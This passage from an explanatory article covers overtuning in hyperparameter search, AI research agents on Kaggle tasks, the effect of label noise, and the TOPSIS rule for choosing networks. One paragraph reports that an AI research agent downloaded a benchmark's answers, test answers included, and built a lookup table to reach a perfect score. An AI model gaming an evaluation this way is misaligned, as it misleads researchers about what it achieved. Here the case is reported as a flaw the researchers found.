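- about 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1
- about 10% had a relative overtuning above 1, so they ended on a model worse than the first one tried

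These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no incumbent improved on the first candidate's test result by more than 0.001 (0.1 percentage points for accuracy), because the denominator of relative overtuning is then zero or close to it. The 10% that ended worse than they began are therefore about 6% of all searches. The true share could be higher, because the excluded group includes any search whose first candidate was the best incumbent on the test set, however bad its final choice was.

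One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had it in more than half of their searches and severe cases in more than 15%. The pooled figures therefore depend on how many searches each collection contributed.

Noise in the test scores probably adds to the measured overtuning. If exactly one of two models is right on 5% of 5,000 test cases, the difference between their test scores has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The best of several earlier incumbents may therefore look better than the final one by luck. Losing 0.3 points counts as severe when the total gain is only 0.2 points, so a severe case can be anything from trivial to serious for a user.

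### What makes overtuning more likely

One of the seven collections was a controlled experiment, which let Schneider and colleagues separate the causes of overtuning. They tested every combination of four learning algorithms, three performance measures, three dataset sizes and four ways of computing the validation score, using ten datasets and ten repetitions. This required 14,400 random searches of 500 candidates each. They then fitted one statistical model for the odds that a search shows any overtuning and another for the relative size of the overtuning when it occurs.

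The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio multiplies those odds. A ratio of 5 would raise a 20% chance to 56%, and a ratio of 0.53 would lower a 50% chance to 35%. The table shows odds ratios, converted from the published coefficients, which are logarithms. The reference case is Elastic Net, a linear model, with 500 examples, scored by accuracy on a single validation split holding 20% of the data.

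| Change from the reference case | Odds ratio for any overtuning | Relative size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.76 | 0.88 times |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 | 0.66 times |
| Average of five random splits | 0.77 | 0.73 times |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.75 | 0.73 times |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.62 | 0.61 times |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 3.4 times |
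| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 3.8 | 8.8 times |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | 5.0 | 15 times |

The learning algorithm has the largest effect on the odds of overtuning. Boosted trees and neural networks have many more ways than an Elastic Net to fit the quirks of a validation set. Scoring by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, doubles the odds compared with accuracy, although the overtuning is about 20% smaller when it occurs. As the search gets longer, the fitted odds rise to a peak of about 2.4 times their starting value after roughly 380 candidates, then fall slightly.

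A second analysis, restricted to ROC AUC and 250 candidates, compared random search with HEBO and SMAC3, two programs for Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next. Overtuning was slightly more likely with both programs than with random search (odds ratios of 1.09 for HEBO and 1.21 for SMAC3), but when it occurred it was about a quarter smaller. HEBO also ended on slightly better models than random search, with test regret about 0.2 points lower, while SMAC3 made no clear difference.

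The statistical models count many moments within each search as separate observations, so their standard errors are probably too small. The sizes of the ratios are more informative than the significance levels.

Test regret measures the resulting loss in accuracy. In the reference case, the final model was about 1.1 points less accurate on the test data than the best candidate the search had tried. According to the fitted model, the loss would be about 2.3 points for the neural network and close to 0.1 points for the linear model with 5,000 examples. The loss is large enough to matter for a lender with 1,000 loans and a flexible model.

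### Selection and adaptation in one experiment

Bayesian optimization can adapt to the validation set because it uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, whereas random search draws every candidate without looking at them. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) compares the two methods to separate the effect of adaptation from the luck involved in picking the best score. The experiments ran both methods on 48 classification and 16 regression datasets, with 100 repetitions per dataset. Each search tried 250 whole pipelines, including the learning algorithm and the data preparation. In total, the experiments trained and tested 6.6 million pipelines.

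To detect adaptation, they averaged the gap between validation and test performance over all candidates proposed at a given step, so picking a winner couldn't affect the average. The average should stay near zero throughout if a method doesn't adapt, and grow at later steps if it does.

The gap grew significantly with Bayesian optimization on 25 of 29 datasets with two classes, on 16 of 19 with more classes, and on only 3 of 16 regression datasets. On one dataset with 48,842 cases, candidates proposed near the end of the search scored about 0.8 points too high on average before selection, and the winner scored 2.2 points too high. Across datasets, the winner's accuracy was too high by an average of 3.3 points with two classes and 2.9 points with more. The median was 2.3 in both groups, so a few datasets had much larger gaps.

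On the four datasets tested with validation sets of different sizes, the gap shrank steadily as the validation set grew under random search, but less so under Bayesian optimization. On the large dataset, the gap for models chosen by Bayesian optimization was 1.1 times the gap for those chosen by random search with 100 validation examples, and 3.3 times with 5,000. Adaptation therefore accounts for a larger share of the gap as the gap shrinks. Bayesian optimization still found better models, so a researcher who switched to random search to get a more accurate score would end up with a worse model.

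An earlier study of an automated tuning program on 17 datasets found no significant link between the number of search steps and the size of the gap. Schröder and colleagues note that the study ran the program only once on each dataset and combined several models at the end, which tends to hide overfitting.

Later results for language models are milder. In a bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) ran 480 searches, each trying 30 settings, to adapt four small pre-trained language models to two tasks. On the task with 8,980 validation examples, the average overtuning was 0.04 points and the winner's score was 0.2 points too high. On the task with 1,257 validation examples, the figures were 0.28 and 0.9 points. Given the models' accuracies, the standard error of a score is about 0.3 points on the first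 task and 1.3 on the second, so both this error and the overestimate of the winner's score were roughly four times larger on the second task.

In Agbaria's experiments, Bayesian optimization led to somewhat more overtuning than random search. The difference was weak, and Agbaria says the data don't meet the assumptions of the statistical test. Schneider and colleagues had found that when overtuning occurred, it was smaller with Bayesian optimization. The two results aren't in direct conflict, because Agbaria's thesis also includes searches with no overtuning in its averages.

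### AI agents that search for models

An AI research agent is a language model that writes a program to train a model, runs it, reads the result and then writes an improved version. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor. It used a five-fold cross-validation score to guide its search and submitted the candidate with the best score. The main measure was the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal in the original competition.

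The best agent won medals in 47.7% of attempts. When Toledo and colleagues picked the final candidate by its test score instead of its validation score (oracle selection), the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. The agents had therefore often produced a medal-winning model but submitted a different one.

The gain from oracle selection overstates what a better selection rule could recover. The candidate with the best test score leads partly by luck on the test set. Medals also depend on a threshold, so a tiny difference in score can decide one. The gain is a form of test regret because it includes good candidates that the agents never ranked first, and it doesn't measure how often the agents dropped a better incumbent.

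In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, investigated where the loss came from. In earlier agents, each candidate program usually chose its own validation split and reported its own score. For the new agent, AIRA2, they divided the labelled data once, at random, and used the same division for every candidate. The agent trains on 80%. A separate program scores each candidate on the next 10%, and the agent sees only the score. They use the last 10% only after the search is over, to make the final choice. They call the two 10% parts "search" and "validation", but in the terms of the loan example they are a validation set and a holdout set.

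The researchers tested the agent on 30 Kaggle competitions, with three runs of 72 hours each, and then removed the new evaluation method to see how much it contributed. The score is the agent's percentile rank among the competition's entries, where 100 is first place.

| Version of the agent | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| With the new evaluation method | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 56.8 | 56.3 |
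| Difference | 15.0 | 19.7 |

These figures come from the paper's table of results, while its text gives the differences as 13.0 and 18.4 points. With either set of figures, the effect is large compared with the standard error of each score, about 3.4 to 4.3 points. Without the new method, another 48 hours of searching brought no improvement.

This comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the new method changes at least four things at once. It fixes one split for all candidates, scores them outside the agent's own program, hides the labels and reserves a holdout set for the final choice. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the last change by itself, comparing final models chosen on the validation set, which had guided the whole search, with those chosen on the untouched holdout set. The difference was marginal. Test performance also kept improving when they chose on the validation set,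 which wouldn't happen if the agent were badly overfitting it. Nearly all of the 15 to 20 points must therefore come from the other changes, but the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

They attribute the earlier losses to inconsistent scoring, such as lucky splits and programming errors. When each candidate is scored on its own split, the candidates share less of their error, so luck affects the ranking more. Programming errors can do more damage. In one case, a bug in the evaluation code produced a perfect validation score whatever the split, so that search could make no further progress.

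Choosing by test score would still have gained about 4 percentile points with the new method after 24 hours, and slightly less after 72. This gain is much smaller than the loss from bad scoring, and part of it is again luck on the test set. The result might not hold for much longer searches, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

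A later test with Toledo and colleagues' software also suggests that the choice of score matters less than good guidance in selecting candidates. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an agent without such guidance reached a normalized score of 0.684, compared with ceilings of 0.748 for a "validation-oracle" and 0.759 for a "test-oracle". If the two ceilings differ only in the score used for choosing, using test scores instead of validation scores would raise the ceiling by only 0.011.

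Some failures can inflate every score at once. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems in five of those 11. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original answers, including those to the test questions, and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. A model that looks up its answers can score well on the training, validation, holdout and test data, so comparing the scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

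The same question comes up when an agent searches for better agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite another agent's code 99 times over eight days. Each version worked on a set of tasks, and the search kept a rewrite only if it raised the average score on data hidden from the rewritten agent. The search accepted seven rewrites, the last at step 85, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

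They then ran the original version and the winners from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks not used in the search. Both winners beat the original on all four, so the search's gains clearly held up. The final winner was best on two benchmarks and the step-47 winner was best on the other two, though only narrowly on one of them, a weather-forecasting task. The earlier winner's lead on those two resembles mild overtuning, but the benchmarks contain different tasks from those used in the search, so the earlier version may suit some of them better.

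### Little overfitting in Kaggle competitions

Kaggle's human competitors also search on one score. During a competition, they repeatedly submit predictions and see each one's score on one part of a hidden test set. The final ranking uses another part. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied many of these competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. According to Schneider and colleagues, they found little evidence of substantial overfitting despite these repeated submissions.

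This doesn't contradict the loss of medals that Toledo and colleagues measured on Kaggle tasks. Their agents searched on scores that their own programs computed from the training data, not on Kaggle's public scores. Kaggle scores every submission on the same hidden examples, outside the competitor's control, which is close to what AIRA2's evaluation method does. Both sets of results are consistent with fixed, external scoring preventing most of the damage, at least when the hidden set is large.

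The competition results compare public and final scores, so they measure meta-overfitting rather than overtuning. A competitor whose two scores agree closely may still have dropped a slightly better model along the way. Many Kaggle competitions use much larger datasets than those where Schneider and colleagues found the most trouble, which had 500 or 1,000 examples and one validation split. A lender with 100 validation loans has more reason to worry than a competitor whose entries are scored on tens of thousands of cases.

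## The argument for reading training, validation and holdout scores together

A lender with only 100 validation loans usually has other scores to hand. Every network in the pool also has a score on the 700 training loans and, at the end of the search, one on the 100 holdout loans. Farias and colleagues argue that the final choice should take all three into account. Their argument has four premises:

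1. A model's score on any set reflects partly the real pattern in the data and partly noise peculiar to that set.
2. Picking the highest score on one set therefore favours models that have fitted that set's noise.
3. A sound model does about equally well on training, validation, holdout and test data, because all four come from the same source.
4. Looking for a model that does well on several sets at once dilutes the noise, because the sets share the pattern but not the noise.

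Proponents see reading the scores together as an extension of early stopping, which already uses both the training and the validation data. Each premise is partly true, but the first two need a careful definition of "noise", and the last two are problematic for the training score.

### What noise can do to a score

Farias and colleagues write the data as Y = M(X) + ε, where M is the best possible model and ε is noise that no model should try to explain. For example, two loan applicants may be identical on all 20 recorded facts, yet one repays and the other doesn't, so no model can get both right. This noise lowers even M's score, but M is the same for every candidate, so it can't help rank them. The earlier split of a score into true performance and luck is more useful for choosing among candidates. That split holds for the holdout set and nearly holds for the validation set, where early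 stopping raises the score a little. Training scores have a third part, bᵢ, which is the amount by which fitting raised candidate i's score.

Picking the highest score favours candidates with lucky errors. Farias and colleagues make a different claim, that the winner has learned the noise. They imagine a holdout set of 100 examples, 20 of which have wrong labels. Model A matches all 100 labels, including the wrong ones. Model B matches the 80 correct labels and none of the wrong ones. A researcher who goes by the holdout score picks A, although B is the better model.

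But A never trained on those examples. In a task with two classes, it could match every label only by being right on the 80 correctly labeled examples and wrong on the 20 mislabeled ones. If the wrong labels fell at random, a model with true accuracy p would do this with probability p⁸⁰(1 − p)²⁰, which is highest at p = 80%, at about 2 × 10⁻²². Even among the 5,600 networks that Farias and colleagues trained in each run, the chance that at least one would do it is at most about one in 10¹⁸.

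What random label errors really do is compress the scores. Let q be the probability that a label is wrong. A model matches the recorded label if it is right and the label is correct, or if it is wrong and so is the label:

expected score = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q + (1 − 2q)p

With q = 20%, the holdout set of 100 examples gives:

| True accuracy | Matches among 80 correct labels | Matches among 20 wrong labels | Expected score |
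|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| 90% | 72 | 2 | 74% |
| 75% | 60 | 5 | 65% |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 50% |

Every difference between models is multiplied by 1 − 2q, here 0.6, but the order stays the same. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that for c classes the factor is 1 − cq/(c − 1). They trained a network on images of handwritten digits with 36% of the labels wrong, and its accuracies on noisy and clean labels after each epoch lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

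Wrong labels make the better of two networks harder to identify, because they shrink the difference between the networks' scores but leave its random variation almost unchanged. In a two-class task, that variation depends mainly on how often the networks' answers differ, since exactly one network is right each time they do, whichever label is on the example. Suppose one network has a true accuracy of 90%, another has 85%, and their answers differ on 15 of every 100 loans. With correct labels, the better network has about a 90% chance of scoring higher on 100 loans. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the chance is about 78%, and the lender would need about 2.8 times as many loans (1/0.6²) to get back to 90%.

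The order is only safe when the errors are equally likely in every direction. Suppose a bank's clerks record 40% of its bad loans as good ones and never make the opposite mistake. Out of 100 loans, 30 are bad, and 12 of those carry the wrong label. Three invented models would then score as follows:

| Model | True accuracy | Expected score on recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 20 of the 30 bad loans, rejects 8 good ones | 82% | 78% |
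| Catches 5 of the 30 bad loans, rejects 1 good one | 74% | 82% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 88% |

In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove that a perfect model still has the highest accuracy on noisy labels if the errors depend only on the true class and each class keeps its correct label more often than it gets any particular wrong one. But noisy labels can reverse the order of imperfect models. Toner and Storkey prove that the best choice is preserved for every possible pool of models and dataset only when errors are equally likely in all directions. In one of their tests, with 42% of labels wrong in a lopsided way, choosing a decision tree's depth by noisy validation accuracy gave a clean accuracy 18% below the best available.

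Neural networks did much better in their experiments. Stopping training by noisy validation accuracy matched or came close to stopping by clean accuracy in 93% of 60 settings, most of them with lopsided errors or many classes. They ran each setting only three times and say their theory doesn't explain the result.

Real label errors are often systematic, so a model can learn them and reproduce them on new data. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. On the ImageNet photographs whose labels the study corrected, the model that ranked first of 34 by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the model that ranked last rose to first. The larger models had apparently learned the labellers' systematic errors.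 This is the closest real case to the worry behind the example of A and B, because the highest scorer on those photographs had picked up the errors.

Those images are a small part of the benchmark, so the effect on the whole was small and the overall ranking barely changed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 103 image models. Accepting further correct answers raised the best model's accuracy by 8 points, but the original and corrected rankings on a sample of difficult images had a Kendall correlation of 0.90, so about one pair of models in twenty swapped order.

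### Should a good model score alike on every set?

To support the third premise, Farias and colleagues imagine a model trained on every possible case of a task, such as all the moves in a game. If the model finds the optimal rule, it scores 100% on any subset. If it is instead trained on a random 80% of the cases and reaches 90%, they expect it to score about 90% on all four sets, because random sampling preserves the statistics of the data.

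The reasoning is nearly right for validation, holdout and test data, but it applies to bad models as well as good ones, because any fixed model has the same expected score on every set it wasn't fitted to. For example, approving every applicant scores 70% on all four sets. How closely a model's validation and holdout scores agree is mostly luck. For a network with 75% accuracy and 100 loans in each set, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 6.1 points.

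The training score is different because the weights have adapted to those particular loans. Some gap between it and the other scores is normal, and the size of the gap alone is a poor guide to performance on new data. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule gives a new case the label of the most similar training case. It makes no training errors, since each training case is its own nearest neighbour. According to *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), with enough data its error on new cases approaches roughly twice the lowest error that any model could reach. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which models do well on test data even though their training error is worse than if they had always predicted zero.

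Large neural networks can also fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if a constant share q of labels is wrong, a perfect fit has zero training error but an error of at least q on new labels. The gap therefore stays at q or above however much data there is, even for the best of these models. The paper also reviews double descent: as models get larger, test error falls, then rises as they approach a perfect fit, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Past the point of perfect fit, every candidate has a training score of 100%, so that score can't distinguish good models from bad ones.

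*Establishment and Validation of a Model of Indwelling Nasogastric Tube* describes a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that predicts feeding tube use after a stroke. Its ROC AUC was 1.000 on the training patients, 0.850 in cross-validation and 0.853 on separate test patients. The training score was far too high, but the cross-validation score was an accurate estimate of the test score. The study doesn't show whether a model with a smaller gap between training and cross-validation scores would have done better.

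A wide gap can still be harmful. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the work on harmless perfect fits in neural networks concerns data with far more dimensions than examples, whereas the loans have 20 features and 700 training cases. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) distinguishes benign, "tempered" and catastrophic results. In the tempered case, the extra error is proportional to the unavoidable error, so the damage is small only when the data are clean. Loan data are noisy, and if the best possible model is wrong on 25% of loans, the nearest-neighbour rule can be wrong on as many as 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%, which is worse than approving everybody. A wide gap on this kind of data is a reason to look more closely at a model, but a holdout score would reveal the same failure directly.

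### Models A and B

In the first invented pair of models from the comparison of selection rules, A's scores fell from 0.99 on training to 0.94 on validation, 0.92 on holdout and 0.85 on test, while B stayed at about 0.85 throughout. Farias and colleagues prefer B because A's high training and validation scores look like overfitting. B's small gap does make its scores the better guide to its performance, but the two models did about equally well on test. A lender who relied on the holdout scores would expect eight wrong decisions per 100 loans from A and get 15, but would expect and get about 15 from B. That difference matters if the lender is setting aside money for losses.

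The two models tie on the test data, though, so B is not better. The example also includes no data from changed conditions, such as a recession, on which B might prove more robust in the usual sense. If A's test score were 0.87 instead, its scores would still fall from set to set in much the same way, and a rule that preferred B would give the lender a model two points less accurate.

A's seven-point drop from holdout to test is also weaker evidence than it looks. With 100 examples in each set, the difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so an unselected model would drop or rise by seven points or more about one time in eight. With 1,000 examples in each set, a change that large would be very unlikely, and the researcher should then suspect heavy selection or a difference between the two sets.

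Before the test, the researcher has only the training, validation and holdout scores, and can apply the shrinkage formula from the discussion of selection bias. If true accuracy varies across the pool with a standard deviation of 3 points, the holdout scores alone give A an expected lead of about 3.3 points. Averaging in the validation scores raises the lead to about 5 points, or somewhat less allowing for early stopping. The researcher would have reason to choose B only if they believed that large gaps go with worse models.

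### A preference for small gaps is a prior belief

Schaffer (1993), in *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, asked whether such a belief is justified for decision trees, which researchers commonly prune to stop them from fitting noise. He describes someone who predicts the next toss of an unfair coin by tossing it several times and betting on the side that came up more often, and he compares two changes to this method. The first is to bet on heads if at least a third of the tosses were heads, which helps with coins that favour heads and hurts with the others. The second is to toss the coin twice as many times before betting, which improves the prediction whatever the coin. Schaffer calls the first change a bias and the second a statistical improvement, and argues that pruning is a bias.

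In his experiments, the class depended on five true-or-false attributes, and he randomly flipped some of the labels in each training set of 50 cases. One strategy kept the full tree, and the other used cross-validation to decide how much to prune. Each experiment had 25 trials, and the table counts those in which the two strategies' trees differed in accuracy.

| True rule for the class | Labels flipped | Pruning strategy better | Full tree better |
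|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first attribute | 10% | 18 | 0 |
| First attribute, or both second and third | 10% | 16 | 1 |
| True if an odd number of attributes are true | 10% | 0 | 5 |
| True if an odd number of attributes are true | 25% | 0 | 17 |
| A new random rule in each trial | 25% | 1 | 12 |

Pruning helped when the true rule was simple and hurt when it was complicated, and extra label noise didn't make it more useful for the complicated rules. Schaffer also argues more generally that if every possible rule is equally likely, the class of one combination of attributes gives no information about the class of any other. The best strategy is then to remember the most common label for each combination, and any pruning that changes a prediction makes that prediction worse on average. Errors in the attributes can change this. When he flipped 20% of the attribute values independently,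 as well as 20% of the labels, pruning did better in 14 of 20 trials with random rules. Wolpert (1993), in *On Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, confirmed Schaffer's main claims with a formal analysis but advised caution about some of the experiments.

The objection is that nobody expects every rule to be equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that treating all rules as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They imagine predicting each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories, and any prediction method gets all three mornings right in exactly one history and all three wrong in exactly one other. If the eight are equally likely, past breakfasts don't help predict the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept that every method that learns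 from data alone needs some bias.

Real data seem to suit a bias towards simplicity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real datasets can be compressed a great deal, unlike nearly all datasets drawn at random, and that neural networks also favour simple solutions. A preference for small gaps between scores could therefore work well in practice, but this depends on the kind of problem and needs evidence from similar problems. Schaffer makes an exception for fresh data, because choosing by performance on new cases improves expected accuracy whatever the true rule is. Using the holdout loans to choose adds evidence, whereas preferring models with small gaps adds an assumption about which models are likely to be good.

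### What averaging the scores gains

Farias and colleagues use a sum to show how combining scores dilutes noise. Adding the scores from the three sets gives 3M + ε_train + ε_validation + ε_holdout, which counts the shared part, M, three times and each noise term once. This reasoning is sound if the errors are independent and average zero. In that case, averaging n equally noisy scores divides the standard error by √n.

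Averaging the validation and holdout scores is therefore much like scoring each network on one set of 200 loans. For a network with 75% accuracy, the standard error falls from 4.3 percentage points to 3.1. The improvement in the chosen network depends on how much the candidates' true accuracies differ. The table assumes 100 candidates with independent errors and uses the same formulas as before.

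| Spread of true accuracy in the pool | Winner's lead over the average candidate, holdout only | Winner's lead, validation and holdout averaged | Lead of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 1.5 points | 1.2 points | 1.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 3 points | 4.3 points | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

The gain is modest. The winner's score also overstates true accuracy by less, 6.9 points instead of 10.3 when the spread is 1.5 points.

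The calculation assumes that all candidates share the same validation loans. In Farias and colleagues' design, the eight copies of each network used eight different validation sets, so seven out of eight pairs of networks were validated on different loans. For the two networks in the earlier example, which disagree on ten of 100 loans, the difference between holdout scores has a standard error of 3.2 points. The difference between validation scores from separate sets has a standard error of 6.1 points. A plain average of the two differences has a standard error of 3.4 points, slightly worse than the holdout score alone. Giving the holdout score about four times the weight of the validation score would reduce the standard error to 2.8 points.

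The training score is a worse addition. With 700 loans it has little random error, but averaging can't remove bᵢ, the boost from fitting, because bᵢ doesn't average zero and is larger for some candidates than for others. In Farias and colleagues' own equations for overfitting, a model that fits the training data perfectly has absorbed ε_train, so that noise raises its training score instead of cancelling against the noise in the other sets. The training score can still help identify networks too small to learn the pattern, since they score badly on all three sets. Among networks flexible enough to fit noise, a higher training score can go with worse predictions, and the best weight for the training score may then be zero or negative.

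Systematic label errors don't cancel either. If the same clerks labelled all the loans, the same kinds of mistakes appear in the training, validation and holdout sets, and a network that has learned to reproduce them scores higher on all three. Its scores may also agree closely, which would make the network look reliable.

Random label errors show how much harm the training score can do. Chen and colleagues describe two typical results of training on noisy labels. With a moderate amount of data, a flexible network fits every example, including the wrong ones, and is right about the true class only a share 1 − q of the time. With enough data, a network learns the true rule and matches only a share 1 − q of its training labels. Suppose a pool contains one network of each kind and a quarter of the labels in every set are wrong:

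| Network | Training | Validation | Holdout | Average of the three | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised its training labels | 100% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Learned the true rule | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The average of the three scores doesn't distinguish them, and with more than a quarter of the labels wrong it would rank the memorising network first. Farias and colleagues combine the scores with a different formula, but a high training score also raises the result, and they rely on early stopping to keep networks from memorising this much. A rule that penalized the gap would pick the right network here, but the holdout score alone would also pick it, by 12.5 points.

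## The TOPSIS selection rule and what its experiment found

Farias and colleagues use TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, to choose among trained networks by combining their training, validation and holdout scores. Hwang and Yoon introduced the method in 1981 as a way to rank options on several criteria, such as fighter aircraft by speed, range and payload. It constructs an imaginary best option and an imaginary worst one from the available options, then ranks the real options by how close they are to the best and how far they are from the worst.

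### The steps, with three networks

Suppose a lender has trained three networks on the loans, with these invented accuracies:

| Network | Training | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 76% | 75% |
| Q | 81% | 78% | 77% |
| R | 80% | 75% | 74% |

The first five steps below follow *American school*, a documentation page for pymcdm, the software library Farias and colleagues used. They added the sixth step.

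1. Normalize each column so that its best score becomes 1 and its worst becomes 0, using r = (x − min) / (max − min). Training scores run from 80% to 90%, so P gets 1, Q gets 0.1 and R gets 0. If lower values are better, as with the number of neurons, the top of the fraction is max − x.
2. Multiply each normalized score by the weight of its criterion to get v. Farias and colleagues weighted all criteria equally, so each weight here is 1/3.
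3. Take the highest v in each column as the best point, v⁺, and the lowest as the worst point, v⁻. Here they are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 0, 0).
4. Measure each network's straight-line distance to both points: D⁺ = √Σ(v − v⁺)² and D⁻ = √Σ(v − v⁻)², summed over the criteria.
5. Compute the closeness, C = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻). It is 0 at the worst point and 1 at the best.
6. Drop every dominated network and pick the one with the highest closeness among the rest. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The networks that survive this filter make up the Pareto front.

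| Network | Normalized scores | D⁺ | D⁻ | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.314 | 0.369 | 0.54 |
| Q | 0.10, 1, 1 | 0.300 | 0.473 | 0.61 |
| R | 0, 0, 0 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 |

The rule picks Q. The filter removes R because both P and Q dominate it, but this could never change the winner. A network that dominates another is nearer the best point and farther from the worst, so its closeness is always higher. The top-ranked network is therefore already on the Pareto front, as long as the filter uses the same criteria as the ranking.

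### Adding a useless network

Another network, S, learned nothing: it approves every applicant and scores 70% on all three sets. A pool that includes networks with only one neuron may well contain a few like it.

| Network | Closeness without S | Closeness with S |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Q | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| R | 0 | 0.56 |
| S | – | 0 |

The rule now picks P, although nothing about P or Q has changed. Adding S widened the range of training scores from 10 points to 20 and the range of validation scores from 3 points to 8. One validation point therefore counts as much as 2.5 training points, down from 3.3, so Q's two-point leads on validation and holdout no longer outweigh P's nine-point lead on training.

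Decision researchers call this rank reversal. In *On rank reversal and TOPSIS method*, García-Cascales and Lamata (2012) proposed changes to Hwang and Yoon's procedure to prevent it. In *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026) use the fighter aircraft to show that adding a fifth plane with a much longer range swaps the ranks of two of the original four. They prove that two options can only reverse when neither dominates the other, and they recommend fixing the best and worst points in advance.

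Accuracies always lie between 0% and 100%, so the reference points are easy to fix at those limits. P's closeness is then 0.795 and Q's is 0.786, whether or not S is in the pool. The ranking is now stable, but the training score can still have too much influence. The rule always picks P because the training scores differ by far more percentage points than the other scores do.

The normalization formula can also change which model wins. Hwang and Yoon's original version divides each score by the square root of the sum of squares of its column, which leaves the differences between accuracies roughly as large as they were. Applied to P, Q and R, it gives P a closeness of 0.76 and Q only 0.35. Farias and colleagues don't report which formula they used, but it was probably the min–max formula of step 1, because that is the default in the current version of pymcdm.

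Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSIS-RAD*, propose a version in which the person choosing sets a minimum and a desired level for each criterion. It removes options below the minimum before normalizing and gives no extra credit above the desired level. If a lender required every network to beat 70%, S would be removed and Q would win again. If the lender instead capped the training score at 80%, Q would win with or without S, because the three networks would tie on training and Q leads on the other two scores.

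### Why the rule picks model A

Farias and colleagues prefer model B in their example of models A and B, but their rule picks A. Model A leads on all three scores, by 0.13, 0.09 and 0.07, so it dominates B and has a higher closeness for any positive weights and in any pool. Step 6 would remove B before the final choice. Capping the training score wouldn't make the rule pick B, because A also leads on validation and holdout.

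The rule counts each score as a benefit and has no term for the difference between scores. Raising a network's training score while its other scores stay the same therefore always improves its rank, even though this widens the gap between training and the other scores. If two networks both score 76% on validation and 75% on holdout, but one scores 80% on training and the other 95%, the rule picks the one with 95%.

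TOPSIS can still reject a network with a wide gap if its other scores are low enough. In the earlier pair, a quarter of the labels were wrong, and the plain average of the three scores couldn't separate the memorizing network from the one that had learned the true rule. With only these two in the pool, TOPSIS gives the memorizing network 0.41 and the better one 0.59. Normalization makes the three leads equal in size, so the better network's leads on validation and holdout outweigh the memorizing network's lead on training.

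Farias and colleagues also tried adding network size as a fourth criterion, preferring smaller networks. With this criterion, B would pass the filter if it were the smaller model, but A would still win by 0.63 to 0.37 if they were the only two models in the pool.

### How the experiment worked

The candidates were small networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 100 neurons. Farias and colleagues combined each size with each of seven activation functions, which determine how a neuron responds to its input. They trained eight copies of each of the 700 designs, or 5,600 networks per run, at the same time on one graphics card, using a method from a companion paper, *Embarrassingly Parallel Independent Training of Multi-Layer Perceptrons with Heterogeneous Architectures* (Farias, Ludermir and Bastos-Filho, 2022). In tests with 10,000 networks, that method was 10 to 10,000 times faster than training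 them one after another.

They kept the same tenth of each dataset as the test set in every run. Each of the other nine tenths served once as the holdout set, and they did this twice, for 18 runs per dataset. The datasets came from the UCI repository and ranged from 126 to 6,430 examples. The paper's text counts 14 datasets, but its table lists 16. The reported total of 1,411,200 networks equals 5,600 networks × 18 runs × 14 datasets, so the averages seem to cover 14 datasets. The paper doesn't identify the two left out.

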